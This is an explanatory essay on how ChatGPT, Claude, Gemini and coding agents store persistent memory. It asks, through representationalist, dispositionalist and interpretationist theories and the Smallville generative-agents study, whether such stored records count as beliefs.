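# Persistent memory in AI assistants and agents as standing belief

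## How assistants and agents keep information between sessions

Persistent memory in an AI assistant is text that the software around a language model keeps after one conversation and gives to the model in a later one. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all have some form of it. So do many agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps by running programs, editing files or using websites. A coding agent, for example, may keep notes on the software project it works on. Each piece of stored text, or record, can be one sentence about the user, a profile of the user that the software compiled from months of conversation, or a page of rules that a programmer wrote. Users can often read, change or delete their records.

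People describe these systems with the same verbs they use for one another. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of its newest memory software, gives the example of a user who comes home from a trip and wonders "why ChatGPT still thinks you're in Singapore". This may be only a convenient way of talking, but a record that lasts for months and shapes a system's replies invites comparison with belief. Philosophers have worked out in some detail what it takes to believe something, including what it takes to keep believing it while not thinking about it. Does a system with such a record hold a belief while nobody is using it, as a person believes facts about her own life while she is asleep?

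For example, a user named Ana tells an assistant that she is vegetarian, and the system stores the record "Ana is vegetarian". A week later she opens a new conversation and asks for a dinner plan without mentioning her diet, and the assistant suggests a chickpea curry. OpenAI gives a similar case, a vegetarian user asking for meal suggestions, as an example of what it tests its memory software on.

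### The model and its context

The model, a trained neural network, does not retain Ana's remark from one week to the next. Training sets the model's numerical parameters, called weights, and ordinary use does not change them. For each reply, the software gives the model a text called the context, which contains the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and anything else the software has added. The model computes its reply from the context and its weights. Even within one conversation, continuity depends on the software supplying the earlier messages again at each turn.

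*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, describes the usual agent as stateless between tasks by design. It takes a task, calls its tools, returns an answer and resets, losing whatever it gathered along the way. In its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, Anthropic likewise says that every session begins with a fresh context.

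The weights hold a great deal of information, such as the fact that chickpeas contain no meat, but they are the same for every user of the model and do not encode Ana's diet. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves a certain setting on. This could eventually put Ana's diet into a later model's weights, but next week's dinner plan has to draw on text kept outside the network.

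### From a remark to a reply

*Rethinking How to Remember* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the mainstream design into storage, retrieval and reasoning. Ana's remark is easier to follow through five smaller steps: writing, storage, retrieval, insertion and reply.

The first step is to write down the key facts, because a conversation is too long and loose to give the model in full each time. In the design that Sun and colleagues describe, the software divides the dialogue into windows, which may be single turns, sessions or topics. It gives each window to a language model with a fixed instruction to extract the key facts, and the model returns short entries such as "Ana is vegetarian". So a model often writes the record, following a developer's instruction, though in other designs the user types the entry herself.

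Extraction loses some of the information in a conversation. Sun and colleagues measured how much of the wording of reference answers remained in what a typical system stored, and found that extracted facts lost 14.5% more of it than the original dialogue did. In one case, extraction dropped the modifier "trans" from a description. In another, extraction with the fixed instruction picked up the Pomodoro technique when a speaker named it but not when a speaker described it as 25 minutes on and 5 minutes off. If Ana had said that she is vegetarian except at her grandmother's on Sundays, the record might well have kept only that she is vegetarian.

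The entry then goes into a database or a file. Ding and colleagues propose that a well-kept record should have eight fields. The first is its value, the remembered content. The others cover who or what permitted the record to influence actions, which users and tasks it applies to, whether anyone may revise it, where it came from, which decisions it has influenced, what type of thing it is (evidence, preference, policy, skill or commitment) and when the system made it. They report that most memory systems represent only the value explicitly. In such a system, the record of Ana's diet is just a sentence that doesn't show whether she stated it or a model guessed it from her recipes.

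A week later Ana types her question, and the software has to find the relevant records, which it commonly does by comparing meanings. A small auxiliary model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so "dinner plan" can retrieve "vegetarian" even though they share no words. If E is the collection of entries, q the question and k the search terms the software takes from q, then the retrieved set E\*(q) consists of the K entries e in E with the highest similarity sim(e, k). Sun and colleagues set K at 25 in their own system.

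Similarity search is one of several options. Some software inserts the same text at the start of every session, regardless of topic. In other systems, the model can start a search mid-conversation by calling a tool, as Claude does when a user asks what they discussed last month.

Insertion is the simplest step. The software adds the retrieved text to the question, and the model receives one longer text. In Claude Code, the user's notes file arrives as a user message after the developer's instructions. Anthropic warns that this makes the notes context rather than enforced configuration, so the model usually follows them but nothing forces it to. A programmer who needs a guarantee has to write a separate rule that the software runs regardless of what the model produces.

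Finally the model replies. With φ for the language model and a for its answer, Sun and colleagues write this step as

a = φ(E\*(q), q)

The full collection E affects the answer only through E\*(q), so a stored entry that the search doesn't retrieve has no influence on that reply. φ also stands for the model that extracted the entries, so in a simple system the same network writes the sentence about Ana and later uses it, with different instructions each time.

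A record can affect what an assistant searches for as well as how it words an answer. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT can use remembered details, such as dietary preferences, to phrase a web search, so Ana's diet could narrow the list of restaurants before the model starts writing its answer.

Ding and colleagues found much less research on correcting, removing or tracing back records than on writing and retrieving them. Of the 435 works they examined, 269 dealt with retrieval and 200 with writing, while 87 dealt with checking an entry before it can be used, 66 with forgetting, and only 27 with undoing the decisions that a bad record had caused.

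### The kinds of record

Products differ mostly in who writes the stored information and in what form. A saved memory is one record in a list that the user can view and delete item by item. A profile is a prose summary of the user that the system writes and rewrites from many conversations. Past chats can also serve as records if the software can search them. Custom instructions are guidance the user enters about herself and how she wants the assistant to respond. Agents also use a notes file, a text file that the agent reads when it starts work.

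ChatGPT's memory began as a list of saved memories. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test with a small share of users in February 2024, and the company launched the feature that April. Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details on its own. OpenAI wrote two years later that, in practice, the system relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember a trip in July, and saved memories only during a conversation. From September 2024, ChatGPT notified users when a memory changed and gave them a link to the list. Memories could go out of date because they stayed unchanged until someone removed them. The entry about a trip in July, for example, would still read the same in August.

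In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reviews the chat history and writes memories from it without being asked. A passing remark of Ana's about leaving the chorizo out might now be enough to create a memory. Free users received a lighter version in June 2025, with continuity over recent conversations only. The saved list stayed in place, and OpenAI has since conceded that this first version of dreaming was never good enough to work alone.

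Comparing three generations of its memory system, OpenAI describes the 2025 version as saved memories plus dreaming and the June 2026 version as dreaming only. Dreaming, a background process, now revises what it wrote as dates pass, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Paying subscribers in the United States got the new version first. OpenAI says it cut the computing needed to serve free users about fivefold, which made a wider release practical. The saved memories list remains available, where the option is offered, as part of what the help page calls the legacy experience.

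The change in design matters to the question of belief because a remembered fact may no longer be a separate item. In the 2024 design, a saved item read "Ana is vegetarian". In the 2026 design, the same information may be part of a sentence that also mentions her taste in Indian cooking and her half-marathon, and the software may reword that sentence next month. Users can read a memory summary and correct it by typing or by highlighting a passage, but OpenAI calls the summary a high-level view that may leave out details the system can still use. The model may also draw on past chats, files and connected email. Some replies include a list of sources, such as the chat or saved memory that contributed, but OpenAI cautions that this list may also be incomplete. The text Ana can read about herself is therefore not quite the same as the text the model receives about her.

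OpenAI explains in *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* that saved memories last until the user deletes them, while details from past chats can change as the system updates what is useful to keep. It advises users to save an explicit memory of anything they want ChatGPT to take into account every time.

### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic has moved in roughly the opposite direction. Its earlier software summarized a user's conversations once every 24 hours, and some enterprise customers still have that version. In August 2026 the company replaced it for most users with a set of short files, one per topic, which the system writes during the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, her next conversation will reflect the change without her having to ask. She can view, edit or delete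 each file in the settings. The files are closer in form to saved memories than to a profile, although one file may contain several facts.

Search over past chats is a separate feature for paying users. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* identifies the method as retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching relevant text and adding it to the context before the model answers. According to the same help page, each project, a workspace that groups related chats, has its own memory. If Ana mentioned her diet only inside a project about catering for her office, that memory would not be used for a dinner plan outside the project.

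By default, the system also stores nothing on subjects that Anthropic considers sensitive, such as health and religious belief. A user can lift that restriction so that, in Anthropic's example, Claude takes her gluten allergy into account when it suggests recipes. A vegetarian diet is not itself on the list of sensitive subjects, but Ana's might count as sensitive if she keeps it for medical or religious reasons. The system does not store some information even if the user asks it to, including government identity numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

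Gemini combines what a user enters with what the system gathers. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how to add, edit and delete saved information by hand, and gives three examples of entries: "Always give me vegetarian recipes", "Remember that I don't own a car" and "Don't forget that I'm an English teacher". The second and third contain statements that can be true or false, namely that the user has no car and that she teaches English. The first is an order, which can't be true or false as a belief can. A record that consists only of an order is therefore at best a poor candidate for a belief, even if it leads to the same recipes as "Ana is vegetarian" would.

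The part of Gemini's memory that builds automatically draws on past conversations. 9to5Google reported in March 2026 that this feature, then rolling out widely, was previously called "Past Gemini chats". Users could see little of what it stored until November 2026, when Google began releasing a Memory summary. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that the summary is officially limited to users in the United States who are at least 18 and have a paid plan, though it also worked on a free account abroad when *Android Authority* tried it in a browser. The summary is a bulleted list sorted into categories such as career and interests, and users can rewrite or delete any line as they would in an ordinary document, according to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*. Gemini keeps a dated history of these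 edits.

Records can also move from one company's product to another's. Google's *Make the switch* invites new users to paste a prepared prompt into their old assistant, copy the summary it writes about them, and import it into Gemini. If Ana did this, a competitor's model would have written the sentence about her in Google's storage.

### The notes files of a coding agent

Claude Code keeps two kinds of records, both as plain text files on the programmer's machine, so they are easy to inspect. People write the first kind, named CLAUDE.md, to record what they would otherwise have to explain again, such as the commands that build the program, the folder layout, or a rule about indentation. A team can share one such file, and an organisation can install one on all its machines that individual developers cannot exclude through their settings. The agent can also draft the file if asked.

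The agent writes the second kind, called auto memory, itself. Anthropic lists four types of note: the user's role and preferences, the user's corrections, facts about current work such as deadlines, and pointers to information kept elsewhere. The agent does not record what it can work out again from the program code. This keeps the notes short, but they leave out much of what the agent could correctly tell its user about the project.

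At the start of a session, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever is less. The detailed notes remain on disk until the agent opens them. Some user-written rules load only when the agent touches a file of a matching type, so a rule about database code stays out of the context while the agent works on a web page. The software normally strips out comments that programmers leave for one another in a CLAUDE.md file before the text reaches the model. When the software condenses a long conversation to save space, it reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk into the context, but instructions the user gave only in conversation may disappear.

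The table shows who controls each kind of record, according to the developers' help pages and, for Gemini's summary, Engadget's account. The model can receive any of these records in its context.

| Kind of record | Who writes it | Who can read it | Who can edit it | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | The user; in ChatGPT and Claude also the system, unprompted | The user | The user | The user |
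| Profile | The system | The user, usually in summary | The user, by correcting or rewriting passages | The user |
| Past chats | The user and the system, by talking | The user | No memory control for this | The user |
| Custom instructions | The user | The user | The user | The user |
| Notes file by people | A user, team or organisation; the agent can draft it | Anyone with access to the file | Its writers, or the agent on request | Whoever controls the file |
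| Notes file by the agent | The agent | The user | The user and the agent | The user and the agent |

Deleting one record may leave the same information in another, such as the chat it came from. Anthropic states that on Claude's business plans, the owner of an organisation's account cannot view or edit an individual member's memories in the settings, but can erase all members' memories at once by turning the feature off.

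### Standing and occurrent belief

A woman born in Porto still believes that she was born there while she is asleep. Philosophers call this a standing, or dispositional, belief, which is one that a person has while not thinking about it. When a clerk hands her a form with a box for place of birth, she thinks of Porto and writes it down. The belief is then occurrent, meaning that she is now considering it, but it is the same belief she had while asleep.

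Two features of the standing belief matter for the comparison. It lasts through long periods when she isn't thinking about it, and it stays ready for use the whole time. If the form had come with "Lisbon" already filled in, she would have corrected it.

The stored record "Ana is vegetarian" is a candidate for a standing belief because its content is true or false and it remains available when not in use. It stays in storage through a week when Ana and the assistant exchange no messages and the model does no work for her. If she then asks about dinner, the software will probably fetch the record and the model will probably leave out the meat. Once fetched, the sentence becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its reply, where it can combine with general information in the weights about which dishes contain meat. The same sentence in the context is therefore a candidate for an occurrent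 belief.

The match is inexact in places. Some software inserts a user's records into every session, including one in which Ana wants help with a spreadsheet. Her diet is then in the context throughout, but the reply makes no use of it. A person adding up figures is not, in the ordinary sense, thinking about her friend's diet. Presence in the context therefore seems too generous a test for an occurrent belief, and a better test may be whether the record plays a role in producing the reply.

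It is also hard to say which standing beliefs a system has. People seem to believe many things they have never put into words. The woman from Porto has presumably never thought that her birthplace is not on the Moon, though she would agree at once if asked. Philosophers disagree about whether she already believed it or was merely disposed to form the belief when asked. Similarly, an assistant with the record about Ana has no file saying that she will not want bacon in her pasta, but the model can work this out whenever the record is in its context. If only stored sentences count as standing beliefs, the system has few, and anyone with access to the storage can count them. Including everything the system would readily produce gives it a great many, most of which depend at least as much on the weights as on any record.

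The stored sentence also does nothing by itself. If someone copied "Ana is vegetarian" onto a slip of paper and left it in a drawer, nobody would say the drawer had a belief about Ana. The record differs from the slip because software fetches it when dinner comes up and the model can then use it.

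## The argument that a sentence in memory is a belief

A stored record differs from a slip of paper in a drawer because the system uses it, and *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) holds that this use is enough to make the record a belief. The paper discusses language agents, which are language models wrapped in software that lets them observe, remember and plan. It proposes that the best candidate for what makes such an agent believe a claim P is that its memory contains a declarative sentence with the content P. In Ana's case, P is the claim that she is vegetarian.

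Their larger subject is welfare, or whether anything can go well or badly for an AI system. They first ask whether agents have beliefs and desires, because all the major theories of welfare give some weight to mental life. They work out what each leading theory of belief implies about language agents, without defending any one of them, so someone who rejects one theory may still reach their conclusion by another. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) is more cautious about the same kind of agent. It says that the technology exists to create key properties of systems with welfare, including memory, but that it remains open whether the technology can already create the systems themselves.

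### The agents of Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely mainly on one experiment, reported in *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023). The researchers extended a language model with software that stored a complete record of a simulated character's experiences in ordinary language. The characters lived in a small virtual town called Smallville, where 25 of them interacted over two full game days, according to the trade publication Synced (2023).

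Each agent started with a short biography that gave its name, age, job, family, interests and a few habits, and no programmer wrote the behaviour that followed, according to Stanford HAI's *Computational agents exhibit believable humanlike behavior*. From then on the software added everything the agent observed to a file called the memory stream, one plain sentence at a time. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) describes each entry as having a timestamp and an importance score that the language model assigned as the software recorded the entry. Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides, gives the scale as 1 to 10. The stream soon grew too long to give to the model whole, so the agent used the scores and the model's judgement of relevance to choose which memories went into the context.

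The agents also used the model, gpt-3.5-turbo, for reflection and planning. In reflection, the model drew general conclusions from the stored memories, for example about the agent's values or relationships. In planning, it wrote a detailed schedule for the day, which the agent could change as things happened. Reflections and plans went back into the memory stream with the observations, so a conclusion the model drew one day could affect what the agent did the next.

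One agent's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The software gave this goal to the planning step together with a summary of important events from the memory stream. The agent then met every resident of Smallville, invited them all, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in planning the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat the sentence about the party as the agent's desire and the sentences about what it had seen and heard as its beliefs. The invitations are what one would expect of someone with that desire and those beliefs.

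ChatGPT and Claude Code have the same basic arrangement, but they record only some of what happens, while the Smallville software recorded everything. OpenAI's dreaming is a rough counterpart to reflection, and Claude Code has none of the daily schedules. The largest difference is that a Smallville agent's desires were sentences in its own file. The records Ana's assistant keeps are mostly about her, and whatever makes it try to help her comes from its training and the developer's instructions.

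Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini warn that agents vary and that the differences may matter. Another of their examples, Voyager, plays the video game Minecraft and keeps a growing library of instructions for making things. Instructions for making a diamond pickaxe may work, but they aren't true or false, so most of what Voyager stores is no better a candidate for belief than the Gemini entry "Always give me vegetarian recipes".

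### Belief as an inner representation

The argument is most direct on representationalism, the view that to believe P is to have an inner representation with the content P and the right causal powers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Eric Schwitzgebel's estimate that probably most contemporary philosophers of mind hold some version of this view. They use Jerry Fodor's version from 1987. On it, a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires if the states it describes meet three conditions: they are semantically evaluable, which for a belief means that it can be true or false; they have causal powers; and the generalisations implicit in commonsense psychology are largely true of them. One such generalisation is that someone who wants a glass of water and believes there is a tap in the kitchen will, other things being equal, go to the kitchen.

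"Ana is vegetarian" can be true or false. It also has causal powers, since having it in the context changes what the model suggests for dinner. Even a record that the search never retrieves could have this power, just as an unstruck match has the power to start a fire. Commonsense psychology also seems to fit the assistant's behavior. If the assistant aims to suggest a dinner Ana will eat, has the record in its context, and has the information in its weights that chorizo is meat, one would expect it to leave out the chorizo, and usually it would. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it hard to resist the conclusion that language agents meet all of Fodor's conditions.

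They add that English is these agents' language of thought, a phrase from Fodor's hypothesis that thinking uses inner symbols structured like sentences. Nobody has found such symbols in a human brain, but anyone with access to an agent's files can read the sentences stored there.

However, a mind can represent something without believing it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes this point about language models and distinguishes beliefs by the standards of correctness that apply to them. Someone who believes it will rain on Saturday is mistaken if the day stays dry, while someone who only hopes for rain is disappointed but not mistaken. Smallville's memory stream held observations, goals and plans, all as English sentences, so being a sentence in the file is not enough to make an entry a belief.

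In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that the agent's architecture does this. The software feeds stored sentences into the model in different roles, and an entry counts as a belief because of its role. This answer suits Smallville, where the software handled goals and observations differently, but it suits current assistants less well. Gemini keeps "I don't own a car" in the same list as an instruction about recipes, and Ding and colleagues found that most memory systems have no explicit field for a record's type. The model has to work out from the wording whether a record is a fact or an instruction. A representationalist can still say that the record has a belief's role, but then much of that role comes from the model and little from the software.

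Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take a more detailed list of tests from work by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein. A representation is a belief if it is accurate where one would expect the system to get things right, if it coheres with the system's other representations, if it occurs uniformly across different subjects, and if the system typically uses it to produce its output. Some records, such as those in Claude's separate project memories, would do poorly on uniformity. A record that Ana is vegetarian could shape the menus Claude suggests for her catering project but have no effect on its suggestions for dinner at home. A friend who knew that Ana was vegetarian would ordinarily know it both at the office and at home.

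Representationalists can also look for beliefs inside the model. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) look for them in activations, the temporary numerical patterns in the network while it processes a text. When the software inserts "Ana is vegetarian" into the context, the model presumably forms some pattern that represents her as vegetarian. This pattern directly influences one reply and then disappears, so it may be a better candidate for the occurrent belief than the sentence in the context.

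### Belief as a tendency to act

Other philosophers define belief without mentioning inner representations. According to narrow dispositionalism, believing P means having a suitable set of tendencies to act and to enter other mental states, for example by drawing a conclusion. Robert Stalnaker's 1984 version defines belief and desire in terms of each other. Someone believes P if she tends to act in ways that would satisfy her desires in a world where P and her other beliefs were true. She desires P if she tends to act in ways that would bring P about in a world where her beliefs were true. Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed in 1990 that someone believes a state of affairs obtains if and only if, given her desires, needs and circumstances, she tends to act as if it does.

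These definitions concern what the whole system would do in many situations, most of which may never arise, and they place no direct demands on a record. The assistant should avoid the steakhouse if Ana asks for a birthday restaurant, mention the fish sauce if she asks whether she can eat a certain Thai soup, and infer that the leftover roast is for someone else. On this view, a system that met only the dinner case and recommended the steakhouse the next day would probably not count as having the belief, even if its record was intact. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that an agent with the sentence in its memory has suitable tendencies in speech, action and reasoning. Researchers can measure how reliably real systems act on their records, and the results could vary between products.

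Because Stalnaker defines belief partly through desire, a system with no desires could have no beliefs in his sense. The Sorbonne slides include an objection from the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who accepts that Smallville's residents are agents that represent their goals, but denies that representing a goal is enough for desiring it. He borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man in a state that makes him turn on any radio he finds switched off, though he sees nothing good about having radios on. The state combines with his beliefs to produce action, much as a desire would, but it seems to give him no reason to turn the radios on.

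Butlin concludes that a desire needs a richer role. The process that selects actions must be subject to standards of success in reaching objectives, and the agent must acquire and change its desires in ways that tend to make them coherent. The Smallville agents don't meet the second requirement, because their designers fixed their goals and the agents' reflection worked on their memories but not their goals.

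This weakens the claim about belief less than the claim about welfare. Quinn's man satisfies Stalnaker's definition of desire, since he tends to bring it about that radios are on. A dispositionalist who keeps that thin notion of desire can keep the matching notion of belief, and say that in whatever sense the party planner wanted a party, it also believed its guests liked music. Someone who accepts Butlin's richer account of desire would need a different definition of belief.

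The difficulty is greater for an assistant with no stored goals of its own. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether the text that language models produce is stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. They find the models' behaviour in games suggestive but the overall evidence inconclusive. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also doubt that a language model alone has stable enough desires to count as an agent. A memory full of facts about Ana doesn't obviously supply stable desires. It gives the assistant information it can use to help her, but the steady tendency to help has to come from elsewhere in the system.

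### Belief as what an interpreter would find

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the best-known defenders of interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs is to behave in a way that an interpreter can make sense of as rational. Davidson imagined an interpreter who begins without knowing a speaker's language and has to work out at the same time what the speaker means and what they believe. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour we predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

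The interpreter relies on what anyone could observe, including speech, and doesn't need to open the memory file. The party planner is easy for her to interpret. Unless she attributes to it the goal of holding a party on Valentine's Day, she will find very little that connects its many conversations and would struggle to explain why the event gradually took shape.

Dennett requires more than a good fit between behaviour and interpretation, since by that standard a thermometer might believe that the room is at 20 degrees. Talk of belief must also explain the behaviour better than treating the thing as a physical system or an artefact does. If a food delivery app stores the setting "vegetarian: yes" and hides every dish tagged as meat, describing it as an artefact with a filter explains what it does, and mentioning belief adds nothing. Ana's assistant is harder to explain in the same way. The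 software put a sentence into the context and the model computed a reply, but knowing this isn't enough to predict that the assistant will query the fish sauce. To predict that, one has to consider what the sentence means, what fish sauce contains, and what Ana is trying to do, which already treats the assistant much as an interpreter would treat a person.

So on interpretationism, the argument succeeds for Smallville and seems to succeed for a good assistant, as long as the assistant's behaviour is varied enough to need explaining in terms of beliefs. The argument is weaker for a system that uses a record in one fixed way.

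### When experience counts as well

Schwitzgebel's own theory, which philosophers call wide dispositionalism, sets a higher standard. It counts tendencies to have conscious experiences as well as the same tendencies in behaviour and reasoning. A friend who believes that Ana is vegetarian would ordinarily feel some surprise to see her eat a burger. An assistant might write that it was surprised, but on this view it also matters whether it would feel anything.

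A text record can't show whether an assistant is conscious. If no current system is conscious, then none fully believes anything in Schwitzgebel's sense. But he allows for borderline cases, in which something has only some of the tendencies that usually make up a belief. On his view, an assistant that always spoke, acted and reasoned as if Ana were vegetarian, but had no conscious experience, would be a borderline case, so the argument succeeds only in part.

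Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that belief needs experience. They point out that few theories of belief require it, and they know of no argument from Schwitzgebel that his theory explains more than a theory that appeals only to behaviour and reasoning. They also imagine humanity meeting an advanced alien species. We could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while being unsure whether their way of thinking made them conscious. The example is persuasive, though Schwitzgebel could reply that we would know only that the aliens were at least borderline believers.

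The argument could also fail on some versions of functionalism, which identifies a mental state by its role in a larger system. Functionalists disagree about how to specify that role. David Lewis proposed collecting the commonplaces of everyday psychology and looking for whatever states fit them. A language agent's states fit them well because its designers built it that way. Psychofunctionalists instead take the role from the empirical science of human cognition. They may well deny that a language agent believes anything, because its text file and neural network work very differently from a human brain.

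### The sentence or the whole system

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposal covers two claims about where a belief is. Representationalists hold that the sentence in the file is the belief, or at least the vehicle that carries it. Dispositionalists hold that the belief is a set of tendencies in the whole system, which the sentence helps cause. Interpretationists also attribute the belief to the whole system. So a sentence in memory can literally be a belief only if some form of representationalism is correct.

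Representational and dispositional theories of belief give different accounts when a record and the assistant's conduct don't match. Suppose Ana deletes the saved memory that she is vegetarian, but the assistant can still search her old chats and finds a remark about it. It goes on suggesting meatless dinners. A representationalist would say that another representation with the same content has replaced the deleted one. On a dispositional theory, nothing relevant has changed, and the assistant never stopped believing that Ana is vegetarian.

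Suppose the record stays in storage, but a fault in the search software keeps it out of every reply for three months, and the assistant recommends lamb. A representationalist can say that the assistant still has the belief but can't reach it, as people sometimes can't recall a name they know. A dispositionalist would be inclined to say that the assistant lacks the belief while the fault lasts. She could also say that the assistant still has the tendency but the fault is blocking it, as a glass stays fragile when packed in foam. This second answer is easier to defend if the fault is brief than if it lasts for the product's whole life.

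The choice of theory also affects how many standing beliefs a system counts as having. A representationalist can count the stored entries, though whether each entry has its own effect is a separate question. A dispositionalist has to include whatever else the system is ready to act on.

### A memory that stores opposites

Suppose a programmer changes an assistant's memory software so that it stores the opposite of each item and reverses it again when retrieving it. When Ana says she is vegetarian, the software stores "Ana is not vegetarian". When she asks about dinner, it retrieves this sentence, reverses it and gives the model "Ana is vegetarian", and the model suggests chickpea curry. Someone could make the same change to BabyAGI, an early agent built around a list of tasks. Its file would then contain an instruction not to write a poem in place of the task of writing one, and the agent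 would still write the poem.

Nobody would conclude that this assistant believes Ana eats meat. It behaves as it did before, so dispositional theories and interpretationism give the same answer. The case is more awkward for the idea that one can find a system's beliefs by reading its memory, because the stored sentence's English meaning no longer matches its effect in the system, and what the assistant believes depends on that effect.

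A representationalist can accept this by saying that the software determines what each stored sentence represents, and that in this system "Ana is not vegetarian" represents Ana as vegetarian. The file still holds representations with definite contents, as long as someone who studies the software can find a rule that translates the stored sentences into the contents they have for the system. This fits the claim in *A Case for AI Consciousness* that a stored sentence's role makes it a belief, but it qualifies the remark that an agent's language of thought is English. The remark is true only if the stored sentences keep their ordinary English meanings in the system, and one has to examine the software to find out whether they do.

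Ordinary systems need some translation too. The "you" in a Smallville sentence beginning "You desire that" is the agent, while the "you" in ChatGPT's "You're going to Singapore in July" is the user. The wording doesn't distinguish the cases, so a model that received the Singapore sentence in a Smallville biography should conclude that it is going to Singapore itself. A note that the deadline is tomorrow is true for one day, and a reader needs the note's date to know which day. Claude Code strips comments out of a CLAUDE.md file, so they have no role in the system even if they state facts in clear English.

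### Bradley's objections

Bradley (2025) replies to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*. He argues that both the behaviour and the architecture of language agents raise doubts about whether they have the kind of mental states that matter for welfare. According to *A Critical Examination of AI Wellbeing Claims in Language Agents*, a summary of his paper by the software vendor OwnYourAI, he mostly sets aside theories that define belief by behaviour. Those theories make it nearly trivial that agents have beliefs, and he doubts that states so easy to have could support welfare. He therefore aims his criticism at the representationalist version of the argument.

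Bradley begins with Fodor's condition that commonsense psychology should be largely true of a believer. John Lin, one of the residents of Smallville, is supposed to believe that he is married. According to the vendor's summary, Bradley finds Lin's married life thin and his dialogue stilted, and notes that some of his behaviour is odd for a man with that belief. As a simpler explanation, Bradley suggests that John Lin is a fictional character. The language model produces what a character like him might say, and nobody in the system believes anything about a marriage.

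How much this shows depends on the belief and on the model. Believing that one is married involves a great many habits, feelings and expectations, and a few lines of text per hour in a virtual town give little opportunity to show them. Believing that a user is vegetarian involves far fewer, and an assistant could show most of them in conversation. Smallville also ran on a model from several generations ago, so its stilted dialogue in 2023 is weak evidence about an assistant in 2026, although the newer system needs its own tests before anyone can say that it does better. The fictional character hypothesis is harder to dismiss, because a better model might simply write a more convincing character.

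Bradley's second objection uses a thought experiment by Ned Block. Blockhead is an imaginary machine that stores a suitable response to every possible input in an immense table and looks up the right one each time. It converses as well as a person, but most people agree that it has no intelligence. Nobody could build it, because a table covering only 20-word inputs from a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10<sup>80</sup> entries, roughly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. But it is conceivable. The Smallville software treats the language model as a black box that takes in and returns text. Bradley points out that replacing the model with a Blockhead that gave the same outputs wouldn't change the agent's observable behaviour.

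The memory file wouldn't change either if the same swap were made in Ana's assistant. It would still contain the sentence "Ana is vegetarian", which would still be true or false. Removing the sentence would still change what the system suggested for dinner, because the machine would look up a different row of the table. The conclusions that an agent writes down in reflection would also be the same. If the system with Blockhead inside believes nothing, then a stored sentence with causal powers isn't enough for belief, and one has to know something about how the model works to tell whether a system has beliefs.

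Goldstein and Levinstein provide some of what is missing, though they are not replying to Bradley. They describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained probes, small separate classifiers, to guess from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. Othello has too many positions for the model to have memorised them, so it seems to have been keeping track of the board, and a model that does this isn't a lookup table. The result doesn't show that a model represents Ana's diet when it receives a record about her, but it makes the comparison with Blockhead less convincing.

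Friedman and Duede are wary of how much such methods can establish. Some probes trained to detect whether a model treated a statement as true failed when the statements contained a negation, though later work overcame some of these problems. Probes also have trouble telling belief from acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on whether or not one believes it. To separate the two, Friedman and Duede would vary the evidence and the practical stakes across many settings and observe what the system does. A good case for belief would probably need evidence from both behaviour and activations, since Bradley's argument shows why behaviour alone is not enough and Friedman and Duede's shows the same for activations.

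The third objection is a limit that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini place on their own argument. They worry that the theories they use would give beliefs to things that surely have none, such as the characters of a novelist who works out each action from what the character would want and think. They compare the character to a marionette, which could behave in arbitrarily complicated ways, but whose every movement can be explained by what the puppeteer thinks about that movement. They conclude that nothing like this has mental states, and they also apply the rule to companies. When Microsoft sues a competitor, a lawyer files the papers because of what the lawyer believes about Microsoft's actions. The slides from the Sorbonne call the rule the Reality Requirement, under which X has mental states only if there is no separate Y whose beliefs and desires about X's behaviours explain each of those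 behaviours.

According to the vendor's summary, Bradley holds that this rule is either false or too strong for its purpose. If a creator had planned every human action and people acted as they do because of the plan, the rule would imply that people have no beliefs. It seems more natural to say that they have beliefs the creator arranged. If the rule were true, it might exclude the Smallville agents too, since designers wrote their initial beliefs and desires.

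The objection that the rule excludes the agents themselves is the weaker of the two. The rule concerns beliefs about particular behaviours, and although the designers gave one agent the goal of throwing a party, they had no beliefs about each invitation it would make. The same holds for Ana if she types her diet into the settings. Her expectation of meals without meat partly explains what she gets, but none of her beliefs explains why the assistant chose a curry over a lasagne.

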